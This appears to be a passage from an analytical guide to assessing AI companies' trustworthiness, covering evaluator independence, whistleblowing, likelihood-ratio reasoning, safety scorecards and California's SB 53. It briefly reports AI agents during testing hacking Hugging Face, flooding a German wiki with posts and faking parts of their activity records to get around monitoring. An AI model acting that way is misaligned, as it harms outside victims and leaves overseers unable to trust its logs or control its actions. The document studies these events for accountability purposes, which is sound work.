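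Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Gyges adds that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time.

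METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier developers' employees, though it makes significant use of free tokens. It raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, so it could afford to replace the $400,000 of OpenAI credits. METR also depends on companies' goodwill for access to unreleased models and internal records, which it cannot buy, and that dependence is a bigger problem than the credits.

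Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some critics also attack evaluators for their links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much of the research on AI risk. This complaint raises the opposite concern from the one about ties to Anthropic, since someone who fears that AI could destroy humanity might exaggerate a model's dangers, while someone with friends at the company might play them down. METR has publicly criticised Anthropic's reasoning, which offers some reassurance about the second risk. An assessor should give that criticism more weight than METR's stated policies, although an evaluator with friends at a company may still criticise it more gently than one without.

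Formal rules on independence have gaps. METR belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations that has called for frontier companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the forum's members are closely tied to the industry through their funders and staff. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that the employment check in the forum's standard, AEF-1, misses recent jobs at the company, past consulting and pending job offers. Rules could fix those omissions fairly easily. Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator may soften its findings to keep its access, which is harder to fix while companies decide which evaluators get access.

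Paying a large commercial firm does not solve the problem either. Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, but *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Good evidence for that view comes from *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), which reports an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. The factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The researchers assigned some factories an auditor at random, paid those auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, and rechecked a sample of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so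 it cannot show which mattered most, and measuring pollution is much simpler than judging an AI model. Still, it suggests that even an honest profession can produce false reports when clients choose and pay their auditors.

### What employees can reveal

Staff can know about a problem months before any investigator arrives, but until 2024 OpenAI made it expensive for them to talk after leaving. In May of that year *Vox* reported that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign, though he expected to lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth.

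Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. *Vox* then published company documents with Altman's signature that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within days OpenAI dropped the terms and released former employees from them, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other.

The innocent explanation is that companies often include such clauses in severance deals, and that executives sign many lawyer-drafted documents without reading them closely. That might excuse a ban on criticism in return for extra money, but it is less convincing for a threat to take back pay that people had already earned. The main lesson for an assessor is that if departing staff could not criticise OpenAI, their lack of complaints before May 2024 was hardly evidence that all was well. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement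 terms in some severance agreements. It acknowledged this in July 2024, said it would not enforce them against people raising safety concerns, and let those who had signed disclose that they had.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and support a culture of open criticism. They also asked them not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline. Some of what the employees asked for has since become a matter for whistleblower law.

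Six of the signatories stayed anonymous, including four who still worked at OpenAI, which suggests that some staff feared retaliation or did not trust the existing channels. But the letter did not describe a specific danger that a company had concealed, so it is evidence about how freely people could speak rather than about how safe the models were. The signatories were also a small, self-selected group. Some had worried about AI before they took their jobs, and their colleagues may have found the hotline adequate.

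A more specific warning became public on September 29, 2026. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the opening of a *New York Times* report about two OpenAI employees who had emailed top executives because they worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. According to messages the newspaper had seen, executives replied that the tests needed to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures.

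Executives answered the warnings, so it is more accurate to say that they overruled them than that they ignored them, as the *Times* wrote. That is worse for OpenAI in one respect, because the company can't claim that the warnings never reached anyone senior. OpenAI later admitted that it had focused its monitoring on coding work rather than research tests, which supports the employees' complaint.

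Hindsight may still make the decision look more careless than it was. Executives at a large company receive many warnings, and journalists write about the ones that come true. The decision would look like a bad mistake if OpenAI's leaders had acted on 45 of 50 similar emails that year, but like a policy if they had received five and acted on none. The emails support the conclusion that executives put the release schedule ahead of a specific warning that proved correct. That is narrower than the conclusion drawn by Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, that nobody can trust the company. OpenAI could strengthen its defence by publishing how many such warnings it gets and what it does about them.

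Resignations are usually weaker evidence than documents, because people leave jobs for many reasons. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, so a sceptic could attribute his departure to a better offer or a lost argument over strategy. Leike also complained about a lack of computing power, and this complaint should count for much more than his resignation because *Fortune*'s sources backed it up.

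Anthropic has also lost safety researchers. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team there, left in February 2026 with a public letter about how hard it was to act on one's values, both inside the company and outside it. He did not accuse Anthropic in it of breaking any particular promise. An outsider can infer from the letter that a senior researcher felt pressure to set his values aside, but not whether Anthropic did anything wrong.

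Outsiders can learn more from a departure when the person gives details, gives something up by speaking, or independently confirms a colleague's account. Several people leaving one team within a few months is also more informative than the same number leaving a company of thousands over a year. Praise from current staff needs the same scrutiny, since many of them own shares whose value depends on the company's reputation.

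## Combining the findings into a judgement about a company

An assessor who checks a company's promises, test reports and incidents will usually find a mixed record. The company might have kept an expensive promise and published a detailed system card, but been late to tell a victim about an incident. Conduct is evidence of trustworthiness only to the extent that a trustworthy company is more likely to show it than an untrustworthy one, so counting good and bad marks would treat them all as equally informative when they aren't.

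### Weighing each piece of conduct

The likelihood ratio measures how strong a piece of evidence is. It is the chance that a trustworthy company would act in a certain way, divided by the chance that an untrustworthy one would. A ratio of 1 means the conduct is no evidence either way, and a ratio below 1 counts against the company.

In this example, the company and all the probabilities are made up. An assessor wants to judge whether the company would promptly warn outsiders about a serious danger. The assessor starts with even odds and multiplies them by each ratio.

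| Observation | Chance if trustworthy | Chance if untrustworthy | Ratio | Odds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept a costly promise | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3 | 3 to 1 |
| Published a system card | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 3.35 to 1 |
| Told a victim only after exposure | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.68 to 1 |

Odds of 1.68 to 1 are a probability of about 63%. The system card barely changes this figure, because nearly every company would publish one. Failing to publish one would have been much more informative. Its ratio is 0.05 to 0.15, or one third, so it would have counted against the company more than the late warning did.

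Comparing companies helps an assessor choose realistic numbers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose. All 13 published terms of use and a log of changes to their models, so an assessor can't use either to tell the companies apart. Only four tested their main model's risks before release and reported the results at launch, so an assessor could use that disclosure to distinguish between companies.

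The answer depends heavily on guesses. If an untrustworthy company had a 0.4 chance of keeping the costly promise, rather than 0.2, the result would fall from 63% to 46%. A sceptic who began by giving the company a one in four chance of being trustworthy would end at 36%. The arithmetic is still useful because assessors have to state their assumptions and can see which ones they disagree about.

Multiplying the ratios also assumes that each observation adds new information. Suppose the costly promise was to delay a launch until outside testers had finished, and the delay also let the company keep a second promise, to publish the testers' findings before launch. Counting the second promise as another ratio of 3 would raise the result to 83%. But if any company that kept the first promise would also have kept the second, the second adds no information and the result is still 63%. The ratio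 for a second observation should compare how likely it was under each hypothesis, given the first observation.

The same mistake can exaggerate bad conduct. A company that was late in telling a victim, a regulator and the public may have made one bad decision rather than three. Similarly, several good deeds in the weeks after a scandal may all be responses to it. An assessor can reduce this problem by grouping observations by the decision behind them and counting each group once.

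### Costly signals

Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market helps explain why some conduct has a high ratio. Employers in the model cannot see how able applicants are, but able people find it easier to get a degree. If the higher salary that comes with a degree is worth the effort only for able applicants, only they will get degrees. Employers can then rely on the degree as a sign of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful.

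The signal works because it costs honest and dishonest companies different amounts. An advertising campaign about safety may be very expensive, but it doesn't distinguish them because it costs both the same.

If a company agrees to open its incident files to an auditor, that can be evidence of its honesty. Suppose a reputation for honesty would bring a company $100 million in contracts, and the audit would take $20 million of staff time. An honest company would gain $80 million by agreeing. A dishonest company would lose another $150 million because of what the auditor found, leaving it $70 million worse off, so it would refuse. But if the company could choose which files the auditor read, a dishonest one could hide the worst and also gain $80 million, so agreeing would not be evidence of honesty.

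The signal also weakens as the reward grows. If a good reputation were worth $200 million, the dishonest company would come out $30 million ahead even with an unrestricted audit, so it might agree to one, although the auditor's findings would still expose it. Assessors should be more cautious about good conduct shortly before a share sale or a large government contract. A small honest company may also be unable to afford a signal that a rich one can easily buy.

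### When silence is bad news

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that buyers should sometimes assume the worst when a seller stays silent. Suppose companies' scores on a safety test are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and each company can prove its score or say nothing, but cannot lie. If customers assumed silent companies were average, every company scoring above 50 would publish its result. The silent ones would then average 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This would continue until only the worst company had a reason to stay silent.

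This works only if customers know that the company has a result. If half of all companies had never run the test, a company with a bad score could hide among them. Under the same assumptions, companies scoring below about 41 would stay silent, and customers would correctly estimate that silent companies would average about 41. An assessor can make hiding much harder by asking whether the company ran the test.

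Publishing also has to carry little risk for the company. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that reporting their models' risks could expose them to claims from people the models harm. Some details would help thieves or attackers. Readers can test such an excuse by checking whether rivals have published the same thing. Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies had disclosed how they protect their models from theft, including Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for withholding other information. That makes it harder for the other five to argue that disclosing anything about their protections would be dangerous.

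Finally, readers have to notice what a company leaves out. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, describes a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime. A careful buyer would wonder which comparisons the salesman omitted, but many people would not. In an experiment reported in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), senders tended to disclose good news and withhold bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The experiment was a simple game, and professional regulators may do better, but it suggests that companies can often get away with withholding bad news.

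An assessor should send every company the same written questions, with a deadline. Silence should count heavily against a company that must know the answer and could easily give it, especially if its rivals have answered. OpenAI's failure to say when it discovered its agents' posts on the German wiki fits this description fairly well. The company should know the date, and publishing it would not help an attacker, though its lawyers may see a risk.

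### Why incident counts mislead

Counting published incidents can reward the wrong company. Consider two invented developers, Hazel and Maple.

| | Hazel | Maple |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 200 | 400 |
| Incidents the company detected | 160 (80%) | 80 (20%) |
| Incidents it published | 144 (90% of those detected) | 40 (50% of those detected) |

Maple had twice as many incidents as Hazel but published fewer than a third as many. If Maple improved its monitoring until it also caught 80%, it would publish 160 incidents, four times as many as before, even though its models were no more dangerous. A regulator or newspaper that punished companies for high counts would give Maple a reason not to look for incidents.

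The number of incidents a company publishes equals the number that happened, multiplied by the share it detected and the share of those it reported. Maple detected 20% of its incidents and reported half of those, so its 40 published cases imply a total of 40 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5) = 400. An assessor therefore needs estimates of both shares, and even rough estimates can show how uncertain the total is. If Maple's detection rate were between 10% and 30%, with half of detected incidents still reported, the total would be between about 270 and 800.

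An auditor can estimate the reporting rate by comparing a company's internal log with what it published. The detection rate is harder to measure because missed incidents aren't recorded. One method is to stage harmless incidents without warning the monitoring team and see how many it catches. Another is to have two teams search the same records separately. Suppose one finds 60 incidents, the other finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's incidents, so it probably found about half of all incidents, which puts the total at about 100. Ecologists estimate fish populations similarly. The true total will be higher if some incidents are hard for both teams to spot.

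An assessor should ask for incidents sorted by severity, the amount of model activity the company searched, and the results of any staged tests, rather than just a count of incidents. It also helps to know who found each incident first, which outsiders can often work out without the company's help. If most of a company's serious incidents become public through victims and journalists, the company is failing either to detect them or to report them.

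### The AI Safety Index

One way to combine the evidence is to use a published scorecard. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute gathered public documents, news reports and companies' answers to its survey. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew about, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the domain grades.

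In the summer edition, Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each and Meta with a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The letters make some differences look bigger than they are. OpenAI's score of 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed for a C+, and Anthropic's 2.66 was just short of a B-.

An overall grade also hides a company's strengths and weaknesses. Anthropic's C+ combines a B+ for sharing information with a D+ for its preparations against extreme risks from future AI. A journalist deciding whether to believe Anthropic's account of an incident would care more about the B+, and neither grade shows whether the company keeps its promises.

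The index's biggest limitation for judging trustworthiness is that the Future of Life Institute largely takes companies at their word. It acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and "must assume official reports are truthful". A company that published convincing falsehoods could therefore get a good grade. The evidence also stops at June 3, 2026, so the grades leave out the attack on Hugging Face and everything companies disclosed about their agents over the following months.

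Missing evidence also made companies harder to judge. Some reviewers thought there was little to evaluate in the whistleblowing records of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation at those companies. As with Maple, a clean record could mean that staff are content or that they have no safe way to complain.

Companies can also change their behaviour to score better on some of the indicators. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and another is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. An honest company could disagree with that statement. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. This is welcome if it leads a company to protect whistleblowers, but a policy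 written to improve a grade is weaker evidence of trustworthiness than one that staff have used safely. For example, reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was reasonable on paper but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

The institute campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, and several prominent members of its grading panel share its concerns. It keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see whether one severe reviewer lowered a company's grade. The panel's views probably affect how low the grades are more than the order of the leaders. Without the domain on extreme future risks, the other five published letter grades average about 2.8 for Anthropic, 2.3 for OpenAI and 2.1 for Google DeepMind, which leaves the order unchanged.

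Mistral complained to Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, even though their customers can build in whatever safety controls they need. This is a reasonable objection to judging such models by their built-in safeguards, but it does not explain why Mistral has no published safety framework or whistleblowing policy, which it could write regardless of what its customers do.

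### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford's index is narrower and measures how much companies disclose about their foundation models (large general-purpose AI models). In the latest edition, published in December 2025, Wan and colleagues scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering the resources that went into each company's main model, the model itself and how people use it. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then respond.

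The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41 and OpenAI 35. (Wan and colleagues also give 43 for Anthropic in one place, but only 46 fits the reported average.) Google scored higher than OpenAI here but lower in the AI Safety Index, which is unsurprising because the two scorecards measure different things.

IBM's score of 95 does not make it twice as trustworthy as Anthropic, because the index gives the same credit for disclosing the water used in training or an organisational chart as for evaluating risks before release. A company can also earn a point by explaining that it lacks some information and naming the supplier that has it. Like the study of the White House commitments, the index is most useful to a reader who looks up individual answers. For example, no company adequately disclosed how far its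 training data overlapped with the tests it used to measure its models' abilities, which a buyer should keep in mind when looking at an impressive benchmark score.

Comparing scores over time is also risky because the indicators change. The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) was down from 58 in 2024, but only nine indicators stayed the same, while 55 were new and several others became stricter. Some of the decline was still real, because companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before. They also became less willing to take part. In 2024, 74% of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit reports, compared with 30% in 2025.

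Taking part in the index seems to raise a company's score. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points after companies replied to their first marks, and one company gained 19. Many of these increases presumably came from corrected mistakes or useful new disclosures, but they also mean that a low score can partly reflect a company's unwillingness to spend time on the index.

EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models, objected to the first edition in 2023 on similar grounds. It invoked Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good once people aim at it, and argued that large companies could win points by hiring staff to write documents of little value. EleutherAI had an interest in the result, since its critique was written by people with ties to an open model that they thought the index had marked too low. The 2025 edition answers part of the complaint by requiring more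 specific disclosures. A company can no longer earn a point with a vague description of what its model can do; it has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for. But the index still awards points for disclosing a practice, whether or not the practice is good.

Wan and colleagues disclosed several ties of their own. One took a job at Google after the team had finalised the scores. Another helped write the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, and the index compares companies that signed it with those that did not. The team also used an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude to help collect evidence about six companies, including Anthropic, though people reviewed everything it found. None of this shows bias, and readers can check the published scores and reasons themselves, which is a better safeguard than a grader's assurance of neutrality.

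### Public trust in AI companies

The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 59% of American adults and 55% of the AI experts it surveyed had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup and Bentley University found that the share of Americans who trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to 31% in 2025.

The Gallup figures do not show that businesses have become more responsible. Most people have never read a system card or checked whether a company kept a promise, and the questions were not about a particular developer. People would probably give similar answers whether or not the leading developers were honest, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and the low figures are not evidence of wrongdoing either. A survey of people harmed by a company's incidents would be more useful, because they know whether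 the company told them promptly.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of Americans and found that those who trusted AI companies more were less inclined to support restrictions on AI. The survey cannot show that trust caused the lower support, and opinions may have changed since then. But if trust does reduce support for restrictions, a company could benefit politically from looking trustworthy whether or not it is.

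### A form of verdict

A verdict should state who is relying on the company and for what, and which period the evidence covers. It should judge each domain separately, giving the assessor's confidence, the main evidence and what would change the assessor's mind. High confidence means no single plausible discovery would reverse the judgement, medium means one serious discovery could, and low means the evidence supports little more than a guess.

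Here is a verdict on Linden, an invented developer, written for a hospital group considering its models. It covers January to November 2026.

| Domain | Judgement | Confidence | Main evidence | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping commitments | Reliable when the cost is moderate, unproven when it is high | Medium | Kept nine of 11 promises that outsiders could check, and delayed a launch by five weeks to finish promised tests. Loosened another promise a month before it would have applied | Better: keeps a promise while a rival launches first. Worse: loosens another one just before it applies |
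| Reporting tests | Trustworthy | High | Outside testers repeated its work on three models and got similar results. Its reports name the version tested and include failures | Outsiders cannot reproduce its results on several models |
| Admitting incidents | Not trustworthy towards people with little power | Medium | Told a large customer about a data leak within a day, but told the owner of a small website about a break-in only after a newspaper had, 40 days later. Will not say when it found out | Promptly warns a minor victim when no journalist is asking |
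| Accepting outside checks | No judgement yet | Low | One audit, for which Linden chose the records. Two former employees give conflicting accounts | An auditor who can choose the records, and former staff who are free to speak |

Before publishing, the assessor should show Linden the draft so the company can point out factual errors, and should record every change that results. If Linden's rivals are also being assessed, the assessor should ask them the same questions and apply the same standards of proof.

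The table has no overall grade because averaging Linden's honest test reports with its treatment of the website owner would produce a mediocre mark that describes neither. Readers also need different things from the company. A researcher can reasonably cite Linden's test results, while the owner of another small website has good reason to worry.

The confidence a reader needs depends on what they stand to lose. The company in the first example has a 63% chance of being trustworthy, so relying on it makes sense on average only if the loss from misplaced trust would be less than about 1.7 times the gain from well-placed trust. A 63% chance might be enough for software that drafts routine emails, but not for software that helps choose drug doses. The hospital group could accept Linden's test reports as a starting point for its own trials. It should not count on Linden to report incidents voluntarily,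 so it should insist on a contract that requires Linden to report them within a fixed number of days.

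## Statutes that require disclosure and make safety frameworks binding

A hospital can write a reporting deadline into its contract with a developer, but the owner of a small website that the developer's AI agents break into has no such contract. A statute applies to the developer in either case. In September 2025, California passed the first US law of this kind, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and the state can seek penalties from those that don't.

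### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 covers companies that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, according to the text in AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Running that many operations would take 10,000 chips about 116 days at a million billion operations per second each. Most of the duties fall only on large developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

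Lawmakers chose computing power because it is easy to count in advance, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. As training methods improve, a company can build an equally capable model with fewer operations and stay under the limit. The law therefore requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions.

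A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards that follow, the use of third-party assessors, and the risks from models that staff use internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

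The words "comply with" turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. A company that broke its framework in 2025 risked its reputation, whereas a large developer that breaks one now also risks a penalty. But the company still decides what to promise. If its framework says it will test for two dangers, it must test for only those two. It can also weaken the framework later if it publishes the change and its reasons, so SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause.

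SB 53 requires a company to publish a report on a new model by the time it releases the model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outsiders took part. A system card can serve as the report. The law treats a model as released once a third party can use it, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after paying subscribers got the model. Under SB 53, it would have had trouble defending that delay by calling the release experimental.

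A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for models used inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public doesn't see these summaries. Companies may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

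SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it, and it bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. The ban could apply to a blog post or an interview as well as the framework itself, but only on a narrow subject. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The ban would not cover Meta's advertising of a benchmark score from an unreleased version of Llama 4, for example.

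Under California's SB 53, developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The law does not require them to tell the victim. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though the office must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027.

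Only the state's Attorney General can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation depending on severity. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. Even the maximum fine may be too small to change a large developer's decision. If finishing a promised test would delay a launch by a week and cost $50 million in sales, a company that cared only about money would skip the test and pay the fine.

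### Protection for employees who report problems

SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a danger, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. These employees may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their managers, or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk.

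Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Directors and officers see the reports at least quarterly, except for reports accusing them personally. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up probably contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove that it would have acted the same way regardless, and it must do so by clear and convincing evidence, which is a demanding standard.

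The weak point in SB 53's whistleblower protections is who qualifies for them. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. A product engineer who happens to notice a problem may not be covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer when reporting a legal violation, including one of SB 53, but it is harder to apply to reports of a frightening practice that breaks no law.

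Another limit of SB 53 is that it does not protect staff who talk to journalists, as OpenAI employees did when they told Reuters about the German wiki. It can protect staff who report concerns to executives, as two employees did when they emailed about poor monitoring before the Hugging Face attack. To be protected, though, they would have needed a job the law covers and a concern about a catastrophe or a breach of the law.

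### Why the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law

*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that, according to the state, the attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Yet the law seems to have been written for this kind of event. Its definition of a critical safety incident has four parts.

| What SB 53 counts as a critical safety incident | How the attack compares |
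|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that causes death or injury | No known death or injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | An autonomous cyberattack, but with no known deaths and no reported damage near $1 billion |
| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but nobody is known to have been hurt |
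| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The deception clause exempts evaluations designed to elicit such deception, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking rather than deception of its own staff. METR and Redwood found that some agents faked parts of their activity records, which also supports counting the attack. However, deceiving OpenAI was apparently not the agents' main aim, and SB 53 does not define how much a risk must rise to be "materially increased". The state's reading is defensible, though a stricter regulator could have asked for a report.

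The attack was too mild to meet the definition. It did not matter that the models were unreleased, since the definition makes no exception for them and the reporting form must include a question about whether an incident involved internal use. A break-in that injures nobody is a useful warning to a regulator, but in most cases SB 53 requires a report only after someone is injured.

The duty to follow a published framework might separately cover the attack, since that duty applies even if nobody gets hurt. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy SB 53, describes the company's security measures. It states that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default" (egress means outgoing network traffic) and that OpenAI's environments are continuously monitored. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the warnings OpenAI had from May onwards and the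 gaps in monitoring that it later admitted. OpenAI could answer that these statements concern the protection of model weights and that "by default" allows exceptions. Whether or not that argument holds, the Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* against OpenAI cites unfair competition and nuisance law in its caption.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted autonomously without a user's request. The attack fits that description better, although OpenAI could still have disputed whether it increased the risk. *California's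 AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 itself became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The changes would require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

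OpenAI's proposed definition covers model behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It would include the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not the incident on the German wiki, where agents filled a public site with posts and are not known to have taken anything confidential. A law with that wording would again do least for the victims least able to make a company disclose what happened.

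OpenAI may have had mixed motives. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, cites an expert who thought the request might help prevent a catastrophe but might also protect OpenAI's lead by burdening competitors. OpenAI was already paying for extra monitoring when it made the request, so a duty to monitor would cost it less than a rival that had not started. That makes the request weak evidence of good character, but a rule can be sensible even if the company proposing it benefits. Lawmakers could limit the burden by applying the rule only to companies above the existing revenue threshold.

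The request came ten days before California's legislative session ended, and no amendment seems to have followed. In November, a Carnegie Endowment report on the law still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents as something California needed to do.

### The Midas Project's allegations

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework and therefore SB 53. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported the first accusation in February. OpenAI had rated its model GPT-5.3-Codex as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its existing safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

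OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it believed this one could not do. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its meaning in the system card. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for this and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. Even if OpenAI's reading was honest, the company settled the question in its own favour in a document it released with the model.

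The second accusation, made in September, concerns the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May. That framework covers hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and describes tiers of risk. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not published tiers for GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project also pointed out that the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI did apply to these models, has no category for loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied, that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach, and that the newer framework explained how its practices matched legal requirements.

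The framework leaves OpenAI some discretion and does not clearly commit it to publishing a tier for every model. OpenAI promises to estimate risks using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", calls most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory", and sets no numbered tiers for manipulation. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also has long sections on whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users and evades monitoring, which partly overlap with loss of control.

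SB 53 requires companies to summarise the risk assessments they carried out under their frameworks, and the results. OpenAI's framework commits it to reviewing the tiers for each category when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. If OpenAI did this for loss of control, its release report should have summarised the outcome. If it didn't, it should be able to explain why a review was not practicable for a model it had rated "critical" for hacking. OpenAI could show whether it did the review by publishing a one-page table of tiers for each model, with reasons for any gaps.

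Neither accusation has led to a public finding. In February the Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the contents of OpenAI's November system card, which is again organised around the Preparedness categories. An assessor using the four answers for checking promises should mark the September allegation "uncheckable" for now. If a court found one violation for each of the three releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

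### New York and the European Union

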